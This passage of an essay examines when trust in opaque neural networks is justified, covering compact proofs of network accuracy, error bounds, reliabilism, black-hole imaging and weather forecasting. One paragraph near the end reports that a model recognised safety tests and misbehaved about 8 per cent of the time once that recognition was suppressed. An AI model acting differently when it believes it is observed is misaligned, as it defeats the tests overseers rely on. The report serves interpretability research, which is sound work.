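Partial understanding becomes more valuable as the number of inputs grows. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of 20 numbers. Checking every input by brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which they estimated at 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3. The cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes.

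Random testing can estimate a network's accuracy without a proof. If the original network made only four mistakes on 5,000 random sequences, that would be very strong evidence that its accuracy is above 99.5 per cent, a higher figure than either of the shorter proofs can guarantee. However, the estimate applies only to sequences drawn in the same way as the sample. The proofs bound the accuracy on each of several groups of sequences, so Gross and colleagues can calculate a guarantee for any other mixture of sequences. This gives some protection against distribution shift, though only among sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63.

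The sub-cubic proof uses the most understanding and gives the weakest guarantee. Gross and colleagues found this pattern across their strategies, but they found the reverse among proofs of similar length. One family of proofs treats the attention table as if only a number's size mattered, and the guarantee was better for copies where this was closer to the truth. So a more faithful explanation gives a better guarantee for the same amount of work, but shorter proofs also discard more detail, and here that loss was larger than the gain. The researchers take the weak guarantees as a sign of gaps in their understanding.

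The proofs also resolve the worries about the tool and the analyst's choices. The general part of each proof holds for any network of this design, whether or not the explanation is correct. A mistaken explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but not make it false. Rounding errors still could, and Gross and colleagues left those for later work. This is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi can recommend such proofs for evaluating mechanistic explanations, whatever method produced them.

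### Why small unknown errors become large ones

The main difficulty is that a proof has to assume unexplained errors combine in the worst way. For example, two parts of a network might each change a score by 10 points in opposite directions, so they always cancel. Someone who knows only the size of each effect has to allow for an error of 20. If they also knew that both effects depend on the same number, they could prove that the error is zero.

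Something like this happens in the network that finds maxima. Separately from attention, the last number in the sequence directly affects the scores by about 2.5 points. For the sequence 21, 20, 20, 20, a worst-case bound must allow for this effect adding 2.5 to the score for 20 and subtracting 2.5 from the score for 21, which is enough to overturn 21's lead of 1.5. In fact, the effect mostly favours larger numbers, whatever the last number is. Gross and colleagues can use such facts by splitting a component into its average effect and its variation around that average. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees 35 per cent accuracy instead of 70.

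In another version, they approximated the table for the direct effect and bounded the approximation error by a standard method. The guaranteed accuracy fell to about 57 sequences out of 16.8 million. Tighter bounds on the errors brought it back up to 63 per cent. The networks and their accuracy did not change, so the difference came entirely from what the researchers could prove about the approximation errors.

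With more layers, the problem gets worse. If a layer can magnify an existing error by at most a factor K and adds a new error of at most d, then

largest error after this layer = K × (largest error before it) + d

With K = 2 and d = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 1.5 after four and over 100 after ten. Real errors may stay far below this bound because they partly cancel. But Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel, and a proof can't rely on the cancellation without explaining it.

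Later researchers have tried to improve the explanations, automate the proofs, or give up worst-case guarantees. Yip and colleagues improved the explanation of how networks add, but the error limits they could prove were still much looser than the actual errors. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examines networks that combine operations such as rearrangements of five objects. It argues that earlier accounts were incomplete, and its own account leads to shorter proofs with better guarantees. This is good evidence that more understanding can help, although these networks are also tiny.

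*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to avoid writing each proof by hand. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, except that it rebuilds the activations of many layers from one list of features. The proposed proof treats each unit in the network as if it responded only to the feature that affects it most, and counts the influence of all other features as error. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30 per cent of the total influence on a unit. The resulting guarantee was worthless for the whole model, but not within a single layer.

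The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty for spreading influence over many features. They could raise the strongest feature's share to 60 per cent with almost no loss in how well the crosscoder rebuilt the activations. In one layer, a crosscoder with a moderate penalty kept 63 per cent of its performance when the researchers retained only the strongest feature for each unit, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder.

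The penalty changed the crosscoder and left the language model as it was, so it seems to have only moved the opacity. But if the new crosscoder rebuilds the activations as well as the old one, it is a simpler description of the same computation. More seriously, the crosscoders worked much less well in later layers. When the researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the model, they recovered over 90 per cent of the first layer's contribution but only 13 per cent of the last layer's.

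The third approach follows a suggestion by Gross and colleagues to replace guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. If 100 independent errors each add or subtract 0.01, the worst total is 1, but a typical total is about 0.1. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. They start with the distribution of inputs and calculate how each layer changes the averages of the activations, how they vary together, and sometimes finer details. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. It did particularly well on rare events, which sampling tends to miss.

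Those networks had random weights, so it is reasonable to expect errors to behave like noise. Training gives weights structure, and Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem that may require information about the training history. If it does, not knowing how a network was trained would matter even to someone who uses a single finished network. Such an estimate also gives up the guarantee, so its user has to trust that the ignored details are typical.

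### It is easier to lose trust than to gain it

The proofs show what a good mechanism contributes to trust. Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of m points over every rival, and the residual can reduce that lead by at most r. The network is certain to be right if

m > r

A user who finds a good mechanism learns about m, but she can't conclude that the answer is right without some limit on r. For 21, 20, 20, 20, the explained lead is 1.5 points and the direct effect could remove 5, so the explanation alone doesn't show that the answer is right. For 22, 20, 20, 20, the lead is 13 points, so the same effect couldn't erase it.

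A bad mechanism can be a reason to withdraw trust even when the rest of the network remains unexplained. People could decide that a diagnosis shouldn't depend on the markers for left and right without a full account of the X-ray networks. In the simpler case of the pendulum network, the units squash their totals into the range from −1 to 1, so at very large angles every first-layer unit that responds to the angle is stuck near one end of its range, and the output almost stops changing. But if a pendulum keeps going over the top and its user lets the recorded angle grow with each turn, the true pull continues to rise and fall. The limited range of the units is therefore enough to show that the network must eventually be wrong, whatever it learned.

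The asymmetry has limits. A suspicious mechanism may have no effect on the output, or another part of the network may correct it. The case against the X-ray networks was strong because researchers swapped the markers and the diagnoses changed. A bad mechanism may also matter only for some inputs. In a typical copy of the network that finds maxima, the attention head doesn't copy numbers below about 7 properly. This hardly affects the average accuracy, since only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences contain only such numbers. But someone who needs the largest of four small numbers has good reason not to use the network. She could learn this from a single table of weights, whereas a test on 5,000 random sequences has roughly an even chance of including none of the 2,401.

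Ramón Alvarado, who argued alongside Symons that simulations need evidence of their own, holds that opacity matters most when people ask how a system fails. These cases fit his view. While a network is working well on familiar inputs, its user can rely on its record and may not care what happens inside. Once it fails, she needs to know whether the fault affects one input or thousands, and she can't learn that from the record if it contains few inputs of that kind. The owner of the network that finds maxima can say that it is likely to fail on near ties and small numbers. GraphCast's users know that it makes rapidly intensifying cyclones too weak, but they learned this by comparing its forecasts with real storms, and nobody has bounded the error that its unexplained parts could cause in the next forecast.

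## How much must be understood before trust is justified?

Weather centres already use learned models for real forecasts without any such bound. On one view of justified trust, this is reasonable because nobody needs to understand a model that has proved reliable. On other views, trust requires enough understanding for the purpose at hand, and some researchers have hoped to understand nearly everything a network does.

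### Trust without looking inside

Computational reliabilism is the view that belief in a computed result is justified if the process behind it is reliable, whether or not anyone understands that process. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed it in 2018 for simulations, and Durán later applied it to medical AI with Karin Jongsma. The view adapts an older theory of knowledge, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Good eyesight is such a process, and people were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone knew how a retina works.

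Grote, Genin and Sullivan's *Reliability in Machine Learning* lists four kinds of evidence that a reliabilist can use. Developers can verify the program and score it on benchmarks, test it in varied settings, point to its record of successful use, and ask whether the relevant experts trust it.

When a model's future inputs come from the same source as its test inputs, mathematics supports this approach. Before anyone draws N test cases, the chance that the measured accuracy will differ from the true accuracy by more than δ is at most

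2 × exp(−2Nδ²)

With 20,000 test cases and a δ of one percentage point, the formula gives about 3.7 per cent. It is the same for a network with 8,642 parameters and one with billions, and using it requires no knowledge of what they compute. It holds only if nobody used the test cases to choose the network. Grote and colleagues warn that a test set is therefore good for only one use, because a developer who picks the best of many networks by their test scores will get an inflated score.

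The formula no longer applies when the inputs change. The networks that detected infections in chest X-rays were reliable at the hospitals that supplied their training images and unreliable elsewhere, so a reliabilist has to say where a process must be reliable. Buijsman, whose view Grote and colleagues discuss, says it need only be reliable in circumstances similar to the actual ones. That is sensible, but applying it requires knowing which circumstances are similar. Two X-rays may look alike to a radiologist while the network treats them differently because of a marker in the corner.

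Symons, Horner and Alvarado's doubts about scientific software apply here too. A program can have far more possible paths than anyone could test, and a record of correct runs covers only the paths those runs took. A network's code has few branches, but each ReLU unit either passes on its summed input or outputs zero, so 30 units allow up to about a billion combinations. A reliabilist can reply that most runs follow the same few paths and the others rarely matter. This is a good reply while the program is used as before, but new conditions may lead to untested paths.

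Alvarado prefers to think of simulations as instruments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that instruments go through a long period of refinement and calibration, during which it is unclear whether they are fit for use. Many learned models are still in that period. Grote and colleagues make the related objection that a record of proper use and the trust of experts count as evidence only in a field with settled standards for using such models. Judges, for example, still disagree about how much to rely on algorithmic risk scores. In such fields, reliabilism may presuppose what it is supposed to establish.

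### Independent checks on a black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. The telescopes collect so little of the incoming signal that very different images fit the same data, so software must fill the gaps with assumptions, such as that brightness varies smoothly. The work takes years. Astronomers published the first image in 2019 from 2017 observations, and published results from the 2021 observations in 2025. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) ask whether opaque networks could do some of this work.

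They think so, under certain conditions. The training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and researchers must keep track of the biases that their choices introduce. If astronomers only want to observe a familiar black hole again at a familiar resolution, the only further requirement is that they have tested the network on cases they had already explored by other means. To trust a network at a new resolution, they would need its results to agree with those of independent methods.

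Astronomers already apply this last condition to ordinary imaging software. When they ran several programs on the same data, most of the images showed a ring, but the positions of the bright spots on it differed between images. So they accept the ring as real and treat the spots as products of the software.

An outside check can justify trust in a network's findings, as a search for asteroids shows. Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in images from the Hubble Space Telescope, and a network trained on their findings marked 2,487 more possible trails. Astronomers examined these and confirmed 1,701, or 68 per cent. That would be a poor record if people had to rely on the network alone, but the confirmed trails are credible because astronomers checked them. The network saved people from searching the whole archive themselves.

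Checking one method against another counts only if the two can make different mistakes. The imaging method PRIMO produced a picture of the black hole M87* twice as sharp as the original. It had learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes how fine detail usually accompanies coarse detail. The simulations assumed a mass that came partly from the original image, so agreement between the two pictures is weaker evidence than it looks. Doboszewski and Elder advise against trusting detail finer than the telescopes can resolve, because no independent method can yet confirm it. Weather forecasters have a similar problem with GraphCast, which learned from records that the European Centre's physics-based model had helped to fill in. If the two models agree about an unusual storm, they may share an error.

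The simulations are the most opaque part of this field. Astronomers interpret the images by simulating hot, magnetised gas falling towards a black hole under general relativity. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, they compared such simulations with eleven observations of its size, brightness and variability. No simulation matched all eleven. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test when astronomers ran it for longer.

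The astronomers could not tell whether the physics was incomplete, one of the observations was wrong, or the numerical methods were at fault. Doboszewski and Elder therefore call these simulations opaque, even though their equations come from well-confirmed theory. They want scientists to work out what happens inside the simulations, but see little need to do the same for a network that other methods can check.

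In the astronomy example, astronomers can always fall back on slower software when they need a check. This works for repeat observations, but it helps much less with projecting the weather of a warmer climate, because the slower method there is a physical simulation whose cloud formulas are themselves in doubt.

### Using a network for hints

Scientists also do not have to treat a network's output as a finding. The philosopher Duede argues that opacity is a problem when the output itself needs justification, but not when the output only suggests what to investigate. In his example, mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometry and its signature, a number from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric properties, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, far more often than chance. They then identified the three properties that mattered most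 to its predictions and used them to formulate a conjecture. Counterexamples disproved the first version, but the mathematicians proved a revised one, and the proof's validity does not depend on where the idea came from.

In his other example, a network predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that didn't, existing theory gave the first the higher risk about 58 per cent of the time, and the network did so 85 per cent of the time. Researchers found three known physical quantities that accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Geophysicists can test a theory built on those quantities without knowing whether the network uses them.

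This is a sound way to use an opaque model, and Oh and Jin reach much the same conclusion about explanations. But a forecaster wants to use the forecast itself, and Duede is less permissive about that use. According to Grote and colleagues, he argues that people trust a simulation as an instrument because they can assess the theoretically informed procedure it follows, and that they can't assess a network this way because it is opaque.

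### Enough understanding for the purpose

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) treats understanding as the aim of interpretability. Understanding comes in degrees, and how much a person needs depends on who they are and what they want to do. Someone refused a loan may need to know only that the decision depended on their income, while the system's developer needs to know much more.

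Fleisher is defending tools like LIME, which explain a network's decision with a simpler model. Critics call such explanations rationalisations, because the simpler model calculates something different and sometimes disagrees with the network. He replies that science is full of models that misdescribe their targets and still help people understand them. The ideal gas law is one:

PV = nRT

Here P is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, T is temperature and R is a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up no room and did not attract each other. For one mole of carbon dioxide in 22.4 litres at 0 degrees Celsius, it gives a pressure of 1 atmosphere. The van der Waals equation, which allows for the molecules' size and attraction, gives almost the same pressure. In a one-litre container at the same temperature, the law gives 22.4 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation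 gives 19.8.

The analogy shows that an explanation can be useful without being perfectly faithful, but that its user also needs to know when it becomes unreliable. Chemists can rely on the gas law because they know what it leaves out and roughly when that begins to matter. Someone with a LIME explanation usually knows only how often the simple model agreed with the network on similar inputs. That may be enough to understand one decision, but it gives little guidance about a new kind of input.

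The purpose also determines how much harm a mistake could do. Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that higher stakes require more evidence connecting a model to its target and more transparency about how the model works. She compares a network that detects skin cancer with one that its makers said could identify people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. The two networks are about equally opaque, but doctors already knew that a mole's appearance can be a sign of cancer, whereas the claim about faces is scientifically controversial, and people have used similar theories to justify discrimination.

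Researchers had offered the second network as support for a theory about prenatal hormones and facial structure. But when they examined which parts of the photographs influenced the network, they found that it relied heavily on things like make-up and hairstyle. A crude look inside the network was enough to weaken the case for the theory, but accepting the theory would take far more than that.

Sullivan limits her argument to using models to explain and understand the world, and leaves open whether it also holds when people use models for practical purposes. The demand for more evidence also applies to forecasts, since a wrong forecast can lead to deaths. Whether some of that evidence has to come from inside the network depends on how much of it outside checks can supply.

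### Understanding nearly everything

The most demanding standard is a nearly complete account of the network. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that the goal was something like a highly precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and he thought recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track.

By the end of that year, a leading group had given up on this goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports disappointing progress towards full reverse-engineering. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away. Networks also compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. The team now chooses tasks with measurable results and tries the simplest methods first. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had earlier reverse-engineered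 the adding network. A summary of his July 2025 interview with Wiblin suggests that catching 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time, which taken literally would miss about a fifth of them, should help if other techniques fill the gaps.

The team's main argument is that partial understanding has already proved useful. Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misbehaviour, but the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers understood very little else about the model, but they could subtract a pattern of activity associated with this recognition, and the rate of misbehaviour then rose to about 8 per cent.

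The team also found that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features generally did not cope better with distribution shift than ordinary classifiers, though it had expected them to. This result should worry anyone who hopes that readable parts will make a network trustworthy in new conditions.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the larger goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that the better people understand why a method works, the more likely it is to keep working, or at least to show some sign of trouble before it fails. He also points to progress since 2022, when researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. Gao's group can now explain similarly complex behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in networks it trained specially to be simple.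 He concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation.

One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable, because being certain of the answer to even one question requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could overturn it. By contrast, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging research by task results rewards whatever beats simpler methods, whether or not anyone learns how the network works.

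Gao's reason is more relevant to someone who wants to rely on a network in untested conditions, because it is close to the reason for trusting a theory. Someone forecasting a much warmer climate cannot check their methods by trying them, as the pragmatic team can. But Gao's reason does not require a complete account. Even a theory of deep learning would leave things out. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* compares a theory that described everything to a map as large as the world.

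### What users of simulations understand

Scientists do not demand a complete account of a simulation before trusting it. Doboszewski and Elder quote Winsberg's remark that those who build and use climate models do not always fully understand which features account for the models' successes and failures. Modellers needed nearly 300 runs to trace one model's excess warming to its clouds, and nobody has yet traced the failures of the Sagittarius A* simulations to their source. If trust required understanding the whole model, scientists would have to give up most large simulations.

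The part of a climate model that these users understand is unusually informative. Newton's second law takes up little of the code, but it constrains the motion of the air in every box at every step. One of GraphCast's 4,096 autoencoder features is also a small part of the model, but explaining it may rule out hardly any forecasts. The share of a model that someone understands is therefore a poor guide to how far they should trust it. It matters more whether they understand the part that determines the result in the conditions they care about.

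### Where testing runs out

A short calculation shows when outside checks stop being enough. Suppose that researchers explain a weather network with a simple formula, and that the formula and the network disagree on a share e of test inputs. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in testing and Q(x) its probability in use, and suppose that no input is more than M times as likely in use as in testing. Adding up over the inputs where the two disagree gives

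disagreement in use = sum of Q(x) ≤ sum of M × P(x) = M × e

If they disagree on 100 of 10,000 test days, e is 0.01. With M = 20, they disagree on at most 20 per cent of days in use.

That limit is sometimes reached. Suppose the 100 days on which the formula and the network disagreed all fell in severe heatwaves, and that such days made up 1 per cent of the test days but make up 20 per cent of days in a warmer climate. In that climate, the formula would be wrong about the network on one day in five. If the disagreements had nothing to do with the weather, the rate would stay at 1 per cent. The overall test score would be the same in both cases.

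For inputs that could never have come up in testing, P(x) is zero, so no value of M is large enough to give a bound. If such inputs make up 5 per cent of use, the formula could be wrong about the network on all of them. The same reasoning applies to the network's own error rate, with "the network is wrong" in place of "the formula and the network disagree".

Researchers need to know what the weather actually did to find out whether the network is right, but they can check whether the formula describes the network by running both on made-up weather. They can therefore test an explanation in conditions that nobody has observed, although they may not know which of the made-up states a warmer climate would really produce.

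Knowing the mechanism helps show where disagreements can occur. If an analyst shows that the formula fails only when one unit reaches the end of its range, and that this happens only above 40 degrees, then the rate of disagreement in use can't exceed the share of days above 40 degrees. Climatologists can estimate that share without the network. Compact proofs do something similar when they guarantee accuracy separately for different groups of inputs.

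For the pendulum, this can even give an error bound beyond the training data. Suppose an analyst proves from the weights that, up to 120 degrees, the network's estimate of the pull stays within 0.01 of the polynomial. The polynomial is at most 0.033 away from the sine over that range, so the network is at most 0.043 away, or about 5 per cent of the true pull at 120 degrees. The user needs both the 0.01, which comes from reverse-engineering the network, and the 0.033, which comes from Newton's law.

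### What to ask for in three uses

Interpolation means using a model on cases like those in its tests, such as another gentle swing of the pendulum. For this use, the user should ask for a good score on test cases not used to build the model, and for evidence that the new cases resemble them. Occasional checks by another method would show whether conditions have changed. The user doesn't need to know the algorithm, though a quick look for shortcuts like the X-ray markers is worthwhile.

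A test score is not enough to justify trust when a network extrapolates, as in a forecast for a much warmer climate. The user should ask what rule produces the result, what shows that the network still follows it in the new conditions, and how much the unexplained parts could change the answer. She also needs evidence from outside the network that the rule holds in those conditions. If she can't get all this, the next best evidence is agreement with a method that would make different mistakes. Without either, she should treat the output as an idea to investigate, as Duede suggests.

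When a high-stakes decision is rare, such as whether to evacuate a city before a hurricane, the network's track record is also short. Suppose a network has forecast seven similar storms correctly. A network that fails on 35 per cent of such storms would still do this about one time in 20, so the record is weak evidence that failures are rare.

A mayor deciding whether to evacuate a city before a storm needs more evidence to trust a network's prediction of a miss than its prediction of a strike. If being caught unprepared would cost 50 times as much as evacuating, and evacuating would prevent that loss, she should evacuate whenever the chance of a strike is above 2 per cent. A warning from an opaque network could easily raise her estimate above that. To tell people to stay because the same network predicts a miss, she would need to believe that such predictions are wrong less than 2 per cent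 of the time. If she relied on the network's record alone, she would need about 150 predictions of a miss in similar storms, all of them correct. No city has a record like that, so before she tells people to stay, she should ask what the prediction depends on and whether a physical model agrees.
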